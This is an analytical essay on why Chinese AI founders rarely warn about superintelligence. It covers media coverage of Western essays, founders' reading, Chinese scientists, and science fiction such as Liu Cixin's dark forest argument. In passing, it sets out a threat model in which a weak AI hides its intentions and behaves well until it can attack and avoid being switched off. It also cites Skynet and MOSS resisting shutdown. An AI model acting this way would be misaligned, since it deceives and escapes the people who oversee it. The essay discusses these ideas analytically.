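Chinese media have summarized several well-known Western warnings about superintelligence for large audiences, even though effective altruism and the rationalist community stayed tiny in mainland China. Chinese founders read many of the same business books as American founders, but apparently fewer of the books about AI risk. Some Chinese scientists were also writing about machines that surpass people as early as 2015.

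### Western warnings in the Chinese media

The best evidence about Chinese coverage is *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) by Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical. Duff analyzed 61 mainland sources that discussed four Western essays predicting superintelligence within a few years.

| Essay | Main subject | Chinese articles |
|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | Keeping America ahead through an AI Manhattan Project | 13 |
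| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | How states might deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 |
| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A race to superintelligence between America and China | Over 20 |
| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei | The main risks of powerful AI and defenses against them | Over 20 |

Most of the articles drew between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six drew more. Duff estimates that "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology" probably reached over a million readers, and the other two essays hundreds of thousands. Some of the interest had little to do with safety. "Situational Awareness" got a second wave of coverage about a year after it appeared because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was doing well.

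The best summaries came from WeChat accounts about AI, such as AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), which each have millions of followers. State-affiliated outlets paid less attention, though The Paper, a state media outlet, covered two of the essays and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. Zhihu threads about Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views, and one user on the site compared humanity to a car whose front wheels have already gone over a cliff while the passengers in the back discuss where to eat.

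Duff classed about 52 of the 61 sources (85%) as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's argument. Some were warmer, such as AI Era, which called Amodei "gentle and elegant" even though he campaigns to keep advanced chips out of China and describes the Chinese Communist Party in his essay as a grave threat.

Readers of AI Era might not have learned about that part. Only 43% of the sources, about 26, mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for "The Adolescence of Technology", probably because "AI 2027" is the story of a race and hard to summarize without mentioning it, while an editor can cut Amodei's remarks about the Chinese government and leave the rest of his argument intact. Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a financial outlet, translated his whole essay except the paragraph that singled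 out the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities".

Duff thinks writers and editors made most of these cuts on their own initiative. Anyone in mainland China can apparently read the original essays, and some sources discussed the passages about China openly, which would be odd if officials had ordered their removal. Editors may have been avoiding trouble. They may also have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics, which would help explain the small audience for an essay on deterrence. The cuts made it easier for Chinese readers to consider the warnings on their merits.

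The study doesn't show whether any founder of an AI company read the articles, or whether those who did read them found them convincing. Duff suggests that contributors to AI Era and Synced may influence important employees at Chinese AI companies, which is plausible but untested. The study also doesn't compare this coverage with coverage of other AI news, so it's unclear whether 20 articles is a lot.

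The coverage came too late to influence the founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax when they set out to build AGI. "Situational Awareness", the oldest of the four essays, came out in June 2024, when all four companies already existed. But the study is evidence against one simple version of the lineage explanation, in which Chinese executives don't warn about AI because they have never come across the argument. By 2026, people who followed AI news in Chinese had many chances to come across it.

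### What the two elites read

Tanner Greer's post on Silicon Valley's "vague tech canon" prompted Afra Wang to write *The China Tech Canon*, which describes the books that Chinese technology founders read and cite. Wang doubts that the founders share a single canon, because one who grew up under Mao has little in common with a recent Stanford graduate who moved back to Shanghai.

Much of what China's AI founders read is American. Lei Jun, who founded the phone and car maker Xiaomi, found a history of Silicon Valley as a student in Wuhan in 1987 and stayed awake for days and nights reading it. Wang Xing, the founder of the delivery company Meituan, recommends Peter Thiel's *Zero to One* and likes to ask people Thiel's question about what important truth few others agree with them on. Ashlee Vance's biography of Elon Musk influenced the founders of three leading Chinese electric car makers.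 One of those founders, Li Xiang, hands out books about Steve Jobs.

Greer noticed the same fondness for biography in California. On The Scholar's Stage, he argues that technologists read about Rockefeller or Oppenheimer less to understand history than to find someone to imitate. Lei Jun, whose nickname combines his own name with Jobs's, fits that description.

At least five works in Wang's essay are also on Patrick Collison's 46-entry Silicon Valley list: *Zero to One*, Vance's biography, *The Lean Startup*, *The Hard Thing About Hard Things* and David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*. The list's three central works on AI risk, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, are missing from Wang's essay. The lineage explanation predicts this difference. But Wang writes mostly about people who built internet, phone and car companies, and includes few founders of companies that train large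 language models. A list of books that influenced American car and phone executives might also leave out *Superintelligence*.

Thiel is popular among Chinese founders, who borrow from him selectively. He was one of the first major donors to Yudkowsky's institute, but they quote him on how to escape competition by building a monopoly. *Zero to One* treats the replacement of people by computers as a worry for the 22nd century, so a close reader could come away less concerned about AI.

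Kevin Kelly, who helped to start the magazine Wired, is much more important in China than in America. He isn't on Collison's list, though a reader suggested adding his book *Out of Control*. Zhang Xiaolong, the creator of WeChat, made Kelly required reading at Tencent and said that a product manager who had not read *Out of Control* had an incomplete knowledge structure. *KK谈写作计划*, a transcript of a livestream Kelly gave from the city of Yuyao, puts the simultaneous audience at 622,000 and calls him the "godfather of the internet". The transcript also promotes Kelly's audio column, so the figure may be too high.

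In *Out of Control*, Kelly argues that beehives, ecosystems and markets work well without anyone in charge, and that engineers who want equally adaptable machines must give up some control over them. In a 2017 essay, he argued that the idea that superhuman AI will take over rests on assumptions without evidence. Readers who learned from Kelly that giving up control can be good design may find "loss of control" less frightening. But WeChat's managers read *Out of Control* to improve a product, and there is no evidence that it shaped their views on superintelligence.

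The Chinese works that Wang describes are mostly practical as well. Founders use *The Selected Works of Mao Zedong* as a manual for recruiting and motivating salespeople and couriers. Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside became a plan for winning customers in small cities before large ones, and Wang credits this plan for the rise of PDD, which owns the shopping app Temu. Wang thinks that classics such as the *Analects* and the legalist writings of Han Feizi still influence how companies handle hierarchy, rewards and punishments, even though founders seldom put them on reading lists.

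Companies also study government plans and newspaper commentaries line by line, and official slogans can appear in company slogans overnight. This probably affects what founders say more than what they believe, because they learn from this reading how the government currently prefers people to talk about AI.

### Yang Zhilin and *The Beginning of Infinity*

Of the AI founders, Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023 and makes the Kimi models, most clearly connects his views on AGI to a book. Wang reports that Yang says *The Beginning of Infinity*, by the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, shaped his thinking about language models. The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook* describes a 2025 interview in which Yang said he was reading the book and picked out two of its lines, that problems are inevitable and that problems can be solved. He applied them to Moonshot, where solving one limit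 of a training method exposes the next. He had earlier compared his work to driving toward unknown snowy mountains, and in the interview he said he hoped the mountain had no end.

The interviewer also asked whether AI would destroy civilization, and Yang said he didn't think so. He added that nobody could say there was no risk, but that people could do many things about it. The newsletter's English is rough (it renders "Claude" as "Cloud"), so it is a better guide to his general view than to his exact words.

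Deutsch's optimism is the theory that people can solve any problem that the laws of physics don't make insoluble, if they create the right knowledge. He thinks they create it by guessing at explanations and correcting their mistakes. Scientific American's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* reports that he expects people to solve war, global warming and the mystery of consciousness. But he doesn't promise that they will find each solution in time.

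Bostrom's argument is mostly about time. He thinks that a system that improves quickly could become too powerful to correct after its builders' first serious mistake. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose people keep trying to control a powerful AI until they either succeed or suffer a catastrophe that ends their attempts:

chance of eventual success = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

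Here p is the chance that any one attempt works, and f is the chance that a failed attempt is fatal. If p is 30% and no failure is ever fatal, people are certain to succeed in the end. If one failure in ten is fatal, their chance of success falls to 81%. If every failure is fatal, it is 30%, because they get a single attempt. Deutsch and Bostrom could agree that the problem is soluble and still disagree about whether to start building, if they assumed different values of f.

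Deutsch and Bostrom also disagree about minds. Deutsch thinks people can already understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory, so an AGI might think faster than people but couldn't have ideas permanently beyond them. He also thinks a truly creative mind can criticize its own goals, whereas Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could pursue a foolish goal brilliantly. Deutsch is suspicious of forecasts about what such minds will do, because nobody can predict the content of knowledge that doesn't exist yet. In *The Deutsch Files III*, Naval (2024) heads one of his conversations with Deutsch with the claim that proving something about AGI is "inherently impossible". A defender of Bostrom could reply that being unable to predict what a powerful machine will do is a reason to be careful with it.

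Deutsch's view is a minority one among Americans who think about AGI, but it is well known. Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch* opens with the question of whether AIs will be smarter than people, and the host, Dwarkesh Patel, wrote a separate rebuttal. When Yang cites Deutsch, he is therefore taking a side in an argument Americans were already having. But he doesn't agree with Deutsch on everything. Deutsch doubts that language models lead to AGI, while Yang said in 2024 that there was about zero chance that scaling them up would prove a dead end.

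Yang was an optimist before that interview. In February 2024, a Tencent journalist asked him what he least wanted AGI to lead to. According to *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*, he said he was fairly optimistic and that AGI could take human civilization to its next stage. He may have read Deutsch years earlier. But if he first read the book in 2025, it gave him a way to express an attitude he already had. Bostrom's book may similarly have given Sam Altman a way to express fears he already had.

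The 2024 interviews also show that Yang knew the arguments on the other side. When the journalist asked about Geoffrey Hinton's repeated warnings, Yang said they showed that Hinton was very confident about how far the technology would advance. He didn't say whether he shared the worry. When he was asked what he would do to protect humanity if he ran the dominant AI company, he said it was too early to think that through, but he would work with others and add safety measures to his models.

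In another 2024 interview, Yang said that future models would no longer need human data, and that models beyond the level of GPT-6 could evolve by themselves and exceed the limits of human ability. He described this as a technical milestone two or three years away. His prediction is close to I. J. Good's idea of machines that design better machines. Yang was hopeful about this prospect, which had alarmed Vinge and Yudkowsky.

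His position has not softened since. At AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing in January 2026, he read out part of a conversation with his model, Kimi. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* summarizes the passage as saying that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilization, and that people can't let fear stop progress. He must have heard that there is something to fear to make that argument.

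### Chinese scientists on superhuman machines

Some Chinese discussions of superintelligence were original rather than translated. In 2015, Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, published an article about a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang saw no fundamental barrier to imitating the brain in hardware or simulation. He reasoned that electronic devices would outperform neurons, and that machines could work without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves recursively. He thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them.

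Huang expected a superbrain to be less narrow-minded than people and to help humanity outgrow its physical limits. He admitted he might be too optimistic, and wrote that it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils.

In 2021, Huang and six co-authors published a paper on technical countermeasures for the security risks of AGI, one of the first substantial treatments of the subject by Chinese researchers. They named three sources of risk: people can't interpret the models, algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and a machine's "consciousness" may be uncontrollable. Logogram thinks these categories roughly match ones that Western safety researchers had already proposed, but finds the paper confused. Huang and his co-authors suggest using evolutionary algorithms to give AGI human values, then say a paragraph later that this would be extremely difficult and that only simulating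 a whole brain would work.

These writings show that an interest in superintelligence could develop in China without a local movement, though Western texts may have influenced it. Huang's article came out a year after Bostrom's book, and the similarities in the 2021 paper could be borrowed or coincidental. His idea of reaching a superbrain by imitating the brain does seem to owe more to his own research interests than to LessWrong. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. Two years later, he preferred speeding up defenses to slowing down AI, and said that people should build stronger shields rather than dull a spear because it is too sharp.

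Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua University in 1978, came to the subject through the weaknesses of existing systems. In 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, he told a conference that researchers were already losing control of rudimentary machines, though they had expected this to happen only when machines became about as intelligent as people. He has also said that people will lose control of machines that surpass them in intelligence. Zhang has some commercial interest in such warnings, because he is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products.

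A third scientist, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and argues that safety should improve as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. He introduced the idea soon after METR, an American group that tests models for dangerous abilities, published a similar graph, so he may have got it from METR.

Logogram notes that Huang, Zhou and Zhang mostly spoke in Chinese to Chinese audiences. They were therefore probably not trying to reassure foreigners, though some experts may talk about safety to look farsighted.

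Founders of Chinese AI companies have had direct contact with these scientists. Huang led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit laboratory where Yang once worked, according to Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026). Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, advised Yang at Tsinghua. Zhang gave the closing remarks at AGI-Next, where Tang, Yang and leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent also spoke. China's AI elite is another small circle. Some of its most respected members have warned about losing control of machines, but the founders around them have not taken up the warning in public.

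In his talk at AGI-Next, Tang said that combining a computer's storage, programming and search might produce "superintelligence", by which he meant a system that perhaps exceeds people in certain areas, a much weaker idea than Bostrom's. He also thought it worth exploring whether models could become self-aware, and perhaps one day conscious. Zhang, by contrast, has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops subjective consciousness, and Huang's paper lists consciousness among the sources of risk. The three men may not mean exactly the same thing by self-awareness and consciousness. Logogram thinks Zhang means long-term goals and the ability to plan strategically, while Tang spoke about machines that can explain what they are doing and why.

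### Founders who trained in America

Some founders could have met members of the three networks in person while living in the United States. The table covers the founders of four Chinese start-ups and one leading researcher each from Alibaba and Tencent.

| Developer | Leading figure | Education | Study or work in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Zhejiang University | None known |
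| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin | Tsinghua, Carnegie Mellon | Doctorate; Google and Meta |
| Zhipu | Tang Jie | Tsinghua | No degree or long-term job |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | Chinese Academy of Sciences | None known |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Lin Junyang, technical lead in January 2026 | Peking University | None known |
| Tencent | Yao Shunyu | Tsinghua, Princeton | Doctorate; OpenAI |

Two of the six studied and worked in America. The count rises to three of seven if one includes Zhou Jingren, who oversaw Qwen as technology chief of Alibaba's cloud business and who has a doctorate from Columbia and worked for Microsoft. The leaders' teams also differ. ChinaTalk contrasts Yang, who has deep connections in both countries and hires people educated abroad, with Liang, who concentrates on domestic graduates. Still, the low count suggests that most of these leaders learned about AI mainly in China, where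 they would have had little chance of meeting a rationalist or an effective altruist.

American training alone doesn't seem to make a founder warn about AI. Yang received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in 2019 (Fortune, 2026). As a student, he wrote papers with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's leading researchers, but Bengio was not yet campaigning about AI risk. Yang says he learned most as an intern at Google, where he picked up the principle that nobody should invent a new algorithm for a problem that more computing power can solve.

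He also spent a month or two in the United States around the turn of 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. He remembers people in Silicon Valley being anxious, excited and awake at two in the morning because they were afraid of missing out. One night he calculated that he would need to raise at least $100 million within a few months to start a company. Yang spent this period recruiting, while Hinton and Bengio were becoming alarmed about AI. He had extensive contact with American AI researchers and brought home their belief in scale. It is unknown whether he had much contact with effective altruists.

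Yao is potentially a better test because he moved to Tencent from OpenAI, where many colleagues worried openly about AGI. In the AGI-Next remarks that ChinaTalk highlighted, he discussed China's shortage of lithography machines for making chips, its weak market for business software, and its need for more people willing to take risks on new research. Those remarks were about China's position against the United States, so it would be wrong to read much into what he left out. Judging whether the move changed his views would require statements from his time at OpenAI.

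### What reading can prove about belief

Founders in both countries mention books partly to show that they belong. Greer jokes that technologists who lack time to read a book will take in enough reviews and podcasts to convince others they have read it. Wang describes a similar custom in Chinese publishing, where one translation may carry four or five prefaces by entrepreneurs. The Chinese edition of James Gleick's *The Information* had forewords by Lei Jun and Zhang Xiaolong, among others. Liang Wenfeng wrote a preface to the Chinese edition of a biography of the hedge fund manager Jim Simons, which fits Liang's first career as a quantitative trader but is little evidence of his views on AGI.

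Popular books are especially poor evidence of a founder's views, because believers and skeptics both read them. A less popular book can be better evidence. If 60% of worried founders had read *Superintelligence* and only 20% of the others had, founders who had read it would be more likely to be worried than those who hadn't, though the book might have attracted people who were already worried. Nobody has published such figures for Chinese founders.

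What founders say about an argument is better evidence than which books they own. Yang's answers about Hinton, the end of civilization and the need to overcome fear rule out ignorance as the reason he doesn't warn about superintelligence himself. But he is only one founder, and an unusually talkative one. Liang and Yan have said too little in public about superintelligence to show whether they rejected the warnings, never took much interest in them, or keep their worries to themselves.

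## Do different science-fiction traditions explain the difference?

The fiction each elite cites is a poor match for what its members say about AI. Chinese technology executives admire Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* and its two sequels, which contain an argument that would justify great fear of a superintelligent machine. American executives who warn about AI often cite Iain M. Banks, whose novels show people living happily alongside such machines. If science fiction explains the difference between the two elites, it can't be simply because each elite adopted the outlook of the books it cites.

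### The dark forest argument

Liu was an engineer at a power plant when the first novel began to appear in a magazine in 2006. In the story, a fleet from the planet Trisolaris sets out to conquer Earth, and people have about four centuries to prepare. In the second novel, *The Dark Forest* (2008), the sociologist Luo Ji works out what civilizations on different stars should expect from one another. He reasons from four premises:

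1. Survival is the primary need of every civilization.
2. Civilizations keep growing, but the total matter in the universe stays the same, so they will compete for it.
3. No civilization can verify another's intentions. A cannot know whether B is benevolent, whether B thinks A is benevolent, or what B thinks A thinks of B. Liu calls this the "chain of suspicion".
4. A weak civilization can suddenly become a strong one, in a "technological explosion". Across light-years, a harmless neighbor may have become dangerous by the time anyone reaches it.

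Luo concludes that the universe is a dark forest full of armed hunters, who must stay hidden and shoot anyone they find. A civilization's morals at home make no difference, because other civilizations can't rely on them. Zhang, in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, compares this to neorealism, a theory of international relations in which states put survival first and can never be sure what other states intend.

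The first two premises are not enough by themselves, as *Dark Forest Theory*, a formal reconstruction of the argument, points out. Two civilizations could want to survive, compete for matter and still make a deal if each could check what the other was doing. Striking also has to be safer than waiting:

strike first if (risk of destruction after striking) < (risk of destruction after waiting)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting carries a 5% risk. A hidden attacker light-years away should strike if its risk of retaliation is only 1%, but a country should not attack a nuclear power if that risk is 50%. Liu doesn't apply the argument to countries. He told China Daily that the dark forest exists between star systems and not between human beings, who belong to one species and can talk to each other. *Is the earth a 'Dark Forest'?* (Blair, 2018) reports that he called the opposite view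 his readers' biggest misunderstanding.

Even between the stars, an attacker cannot know who else is watching. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, modeled an agent that has found one neighbor but may have missed others. In Dam's example the neighbor is certain to attack in every later period, which ought to make striking an easy choice. If nobody else interferes, an agent that strikes can expect to be present at the start of 2.63 periods out of three, against 1.91 if it does nothing. Dam calculated how likely interference can be before striking stops being reliably better:

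threshold = m ÷ (m + a × (n − 1))

Here m is the advantage of striking when nobody interferes (0.722 periods), a is the chance of surviving a period without an attack (0.9), and n is the number of later periods (2). The threshold is 0.722 ÷ 1.622, or about 45%. If the chance of interference is above the threshold, the best choice depends on what the hidden parties would do, and they might help an agent that did not strike. With 200 later periods, the threshold falls to about 4%.

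### The argument applied to a machine

Each of Luo's premises still has force if a superintelligent machine takes the place of the distant civilization.

| Premise | Between civilizations | Between people and a superintelligent machine |
|---|---|---|
| Survival comes first | Every civilization wants to continue | A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on |
| Resources are finite | Growing civilizations compete for matter | The machine could use the land, energy and materials that people need |
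| Chain of suspicion | Nobody can verify a stranger's intentions | Good behavior in tests doesn't prove that the machine has good goals |
| Technological explosion | A weak neighbor may leap ahead | AI that improves itself may leap ahead of people |

The right-hand column is close to Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence*, which came out six years after *The Dark Forest*.

A weak machine that compares attacking with waiting also has a reason to hide its intentions. Suppose it expects a 30% chance that people will switch it off if it waits. While it is weak, an attack would have a 90% chance of failing and leading people to switch it off, so it waits and behaves well. Once the chance of failure falls to 5%, it attacks. Bostrom worried about this change of behavior. People have their best chance to stop the machine while it still looks harmless.

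Hollywood used the same logic years before Liu did. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the military computer Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to turn it off, and it starts a nuclear war to stop them.

The analogy is imperfect because people build the machine, choose how to train it and can partly see what is happening inside it, while Luo knows almost nothing about the civilizations he fears. People can also talk to a machine, but that helps only if they can tell whether it is honest, which is the difficulty that the chain of suspicion describes. So a founder who took the novel seriously and expected superintelligence soon would have about as much reason to worry as a reader of Bostrom.

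### What Liu thinks of AI

Liu himself has compared AI to aliens. In October 2026 he told the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily that if AI passed the singularity while people stayed at their present level, it would have become an "alien" (外星人), and people would first have to face the question of survival it raised. The remark appears in the Chinese interview, *《三体》发表20年，人民日报对话刘慈欣* (陈, 2026). The shorter English version, *A conversation with Liu Cixin* (People's Daily, 2026), omits it, which makes Liu seem more relaxed.

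He is also very fond of AI. He said in the same interview that people evolved to survive in the wilderness and will never spread through the universe with their present abilities, but that AI could overcome those limits. He thought the resulting future would be meaningful even though it might not belong to humans. In December 2025 he had told the South China Morning Post that he would be happy if AI surpassed humans.

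Liu doesn't expect a takeover soon. In May 2023, Qu reported him as saying that ChatGPT would not lead to AI ruling people as it does in science fiction. In a dialogue published in *Science Writing Review* in March 2026, he said AI might start with routine tasks, move gradually into more important decisions and end up doing much or even most of people's work. The two remarks are compatible because the earlier one was only about ChatGPT. When People's Daily asked him how to prepare for a singularity, he answered that people still had many options and might merge with the machines.

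Liu could therefore accept much of Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast, in which machines replace people as the leading intelligence on Earth, but find it less terrible than Yudkowsky does. They would disagree more about values than about facts. Some Americans share Liu's attitude. Elon Musk has said that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. A Chinese founder who felt as Liu does would have little reason to warn that machines might surpass people, but the leading Chinese AI founders do not seem to have named Liu as a source of such a view.

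### The book as a guide to business

Chinese executives have mostly used the trilogy to talk about competition. According to the columnist 魏 (2015), science-fiction books in China usually sold a few thousand copies when Liu Cixin was writing it, and the heads of internet companies helped make it a mass success. Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company 360, took a small part in a planned film of the first novel, as an expert in a military think tank. Lei Jun of Xiaomi, Robin Li of Baidu and Liu Chuanzhi of Lenovo praised the trilogy. At a University of Hong Kong forum in mid-2015, Pony Ma of Tencent said he was reading *The Three-Body Problem* and some of Liu Cixin's recent short stories. 魏 added that the executives loved the book, at least on the surface.

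In 2018, Wu Yan, a professor who studies science fiction, told China Daily that Lei thought the work had given him secret ideas about how to compete in a market. Wu also repeated hearsay that Lei's whole company had to study it. Ken Liu, who translated the first novel into English, said commentators likened China's ruthless IT companies to the novels' cosmos, in which every civilization puts survival first.

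Some of Liu's inventions became business terms. In the third novel, aliens destroy the solar system by flattening it into two dimensions. In business, a "dimensional reduction strike" (降维打击) means attacking a rival from a position it cannot match, for example by giving away the product it sells. An executive who keeps a strategy secret can be called a "wallfacer", after the characters who hide their plans from everyone. Wang reports that such phrases are common shorthand in boardrooms and policy circles, and that many essays have offered lessons in "Three-Body management science".

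These examples are about phones, search engines and price wars, and the ones with known dates are from before ChatGPT. A manager who calls the market a dark forest needn't believe anything about aliens. Zhou is a partial exception because he took part in the March 2026 dialogue, where the moderator first asked Liu whether AI would make people obsolete. But sitting on a panel with Liu doesn't show that Zhou agrees with him.

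### How a frightening novel could reduce worry about AI

If the trilogy did make Chinese founders less worried about AI, it must have done so through something other than the dark forest argument, perhaps by directing their fear at other people. Zhang describes a loose group of Chinese techno-nationalists, known online as the "industrial party" (工业党), who use the novels to support their view that technologically backward nations are always in danger from advanced ones. In a popular thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, the most upvoted answers compared Earth to China and Trisolaris, the stronger civilization that threatens it, to the United States. One of these answers, from the official account of the Communist Youth League, received more than 80,000 votes.

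The plot encourages this reading. Before invading, the Trisolarans send proton-sized computers called sophons to sabotage physics experiments on Earth so that humans cannot catch up. Whitman Cobb (2021), in *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice*, calls this "technological strangulation" and compares it to rules against the spread of missile and nuclear technology. A reader with sophons in mind could easily see American limits on chip sales, or an American proposal to slow AI down, as an attempt to keep China weak. That would explain hostility to a pause, but not why someone would think AI is safe.

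The third novel, *Death's End*, could also persuade readers that restraint is dangerous. Luo protects Earth by threatening to reveal both planets' locations to the rest of the universe. When the gentler Cheng Xin replaces him, the Trisolarans estimate her "degree of deterrence" at 10%, compared with about 90% for Luo, and attack at once. Later, the authorities ban research into light-speed travel because they fear its effects on society. When the solar system collapses, almost nobody has a ship that can escape. A reader who applied this plot to AI would conclude that stopping dangerous research can be deadlier than continuing it.

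This seems the more plausible of the two mechanisms, because it applies directly to AI. It also fits Callahan's (2023) argument in *China's Global Strategy as Science Fiction* that Liu treats technology as the answer to human problems and does not fear it. Still, people can reach the same conclusion without reading Liu. Marc Andreessen, for example, argues that delaying AI will cause deaths, and his manifesto draws on American and European thinkers.

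The evidence for both mechanisms comes from anonymous readers and scholars' interpretations, because the executives' own comments about the book are too brief to test either one. Liu told People's Daily that he put the dark parts in the trilogy to grip readers, but that people now take them for real laws of the universe. He would hesitate to include them if he could start again.

### Chinese stories about AI

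The best-known AI in Chinese film is frightening. *The Wandering Earth* (2019), based on a novella by Liu, is about people who turn the planet into a spaceship to escape the dying sun. MOSS, the computer that runs a space station traveling ahead of Earth, calculates that the planet is doomed and prepares to leave with a store of human embryos and seeds. An astronaut stops it by setting it on fire. In the 2023 sequel, MOSS turns out to have helped cause earlier disasters, and it concludes that the best way to preserve human civilization is to destroy humanity.

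MOSS is a clear example of the problem Bostrom describes, in which a capable system pursues its assigned goal in a way nobody wanted. Tens of millions of people in China saw the first film, so the idea was familiar there even if few of them had heard of Bostrom. MOSS isn't in Liu's novella. The filmmakers gave it a camera eye that recalls HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Liu says *2001* is one of the two works by Arthur C. Clarke that impressed him most.

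Other Chinese stories are friendlier. Callahan describes one by Hao Jingfang in which a global AI looks after a boy of three and a half and learns to be a friend as he learns to be a scientist. In *AI 2041* (2021), the novelist Chen Qiufan wrote ten stories about the near future, and Kai-Fu Lee, who later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, added an essay to each. Lee is the clearest case of a Chinese AI executive helping to create science fiction. He wanted stories based on technology that could plausibly exist within 20 years, which largely ruled out superintelligence. He did warn about autonomous weapons, a danger that people would direct.

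*Imagining AI* (2023), a collection edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, compares how different cultures picture intelligent machines. It includes a chapter by Wu Yan on AI in Chinese fiction from ancient times to the era of Deng Xiaoping. In one old Taoist story, Yanshi builds a singing and dancing automaton for a king. When it winks at the king's concubines, the furious king is ready to execute Yanshi, who saves himself by taking the machine apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint.

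These examples don't establish a calm tradition. RADII's *Liu Cixin’s Cosmic Sociology Brings Optimism to Chinese Sci-Fi* contrasts Liu's optimism with the dystopian outlook of much modern Western science fiction, though his trilogy ends with the solar system destroyed. Liu told China Daily that the Bible keeps Westerners thinking about the end of the world, while Chinese culture "has no end-of-days complex". By then, the first volume of his trilogy, which is about possible human extinction, had sold more than a million copies in Chinese.

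### What American executives cite

Jordan Schneider offered Thompson "sort of a hot take" about the hopes of Western AI builders. He argued that they believe they are creating the future they found in the science fiction they read when young, such as Banks's *The Player of Games*, and that this influences how they talk about AI's potential.

The executives' own references partly support him.

| Executive | Work | Occasion | Machines in the story |
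|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | *The Terminator* | Television interview about his investments in AI, June 2014 | Try to wipe people out |
| Elon Musk | Banks's Culture novels | Named SpaceX's landing platforms after Culture spaceships, 2015 | Look after people and run society |
| Mark Zuckerberg | *The Player of Games* | Public reading list, 2015 | Look after people and run society |
| Sam Altman | *Her* | One-word post when OpenAI announced a new voice for ChatGPT, May 2024 | Befriend people, outgrow them and leave |
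| Dario Amodei | *The Player of Games* | Essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Look after people and run society |

A liking for Banks doesn't predict who warns about AI. Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg have all cited him, but only Amodei and Musk warn about AI. In July 2017 Zuckerberg called people who drum up doomsday scenarios about it "pretty irresponsible". Jeff Bezos, whose dreams of space habitats Wang traces partly to the Culture novels, is not known for warning that AI could escape control either.

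Isaac Asimov is another reassuring influence. His robots must obey three laws, the first of which forbids them to harm people. He coined the term "Frankenstein complex" for what he considered an irrational fear of robots. Wang says founders in Palo Alto cafés often quote his *Foundation* novels, which are mainly about the fall of a galactic empire. She also connects Musk with Robert Heinlein's stories of settling other planets.

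*The Terminator* is the clearest example of frightening fiction. Musk brought it up two months before he recommended Bostrom's book, but by then he had known Demis Hassabis for about two years and had invested in DeepMind. He may simply have picked a film that television viewers would recognize.

Hopeful fiction could still have contributed to fear of AGI. In Banks's novels, machines called Minds are far more intelligent than people, who live pleasant lives largely because the Minds want them to. Banks may have made superintelligence seem plausible to readers, who may then have wondered what would happen if the machines were less kind. Yudkowsky and Bostrom may then have given them reasons to think that kindness would be hard to build in. But Liu's readers are also used to minds far more intelligent than their own, so if this explanation is right, they should have been just as receptive to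 Bostrom's argument.

Amodei uses both hopeful and worrying stories. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he cites *The Player of Games* to suggest that fairness and cooperation tend to win in the end. He opened *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. An astronomer says that if she met aliens, she would ask how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Amodei warns about extinction even though the aliens in Sagan's story have advice to give, while those in Liu's fiction would probably attack.

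### Does fiction change what people believe?

Whitman Cobb describes a theory by the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave that popular culture gives people "synthetic experiences", a kind of false memory that they use to understand real events. Someone who has watched Skynet destroy the world may react to news of a rogue AI as if they had seen something similar before.

People use fiction to picture AI. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) quotes a study in which most participants, when asked for their impressions of AI, described watching science-fiction films. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan surveyed a representative sample of the British public about eight common narratives about AI, half of them hopeful and half fearful. Only the narratives about having more free time and about living longer produced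 more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. The survey measured how people felt about the narratives but didn't test whether stories had caused those feelings.

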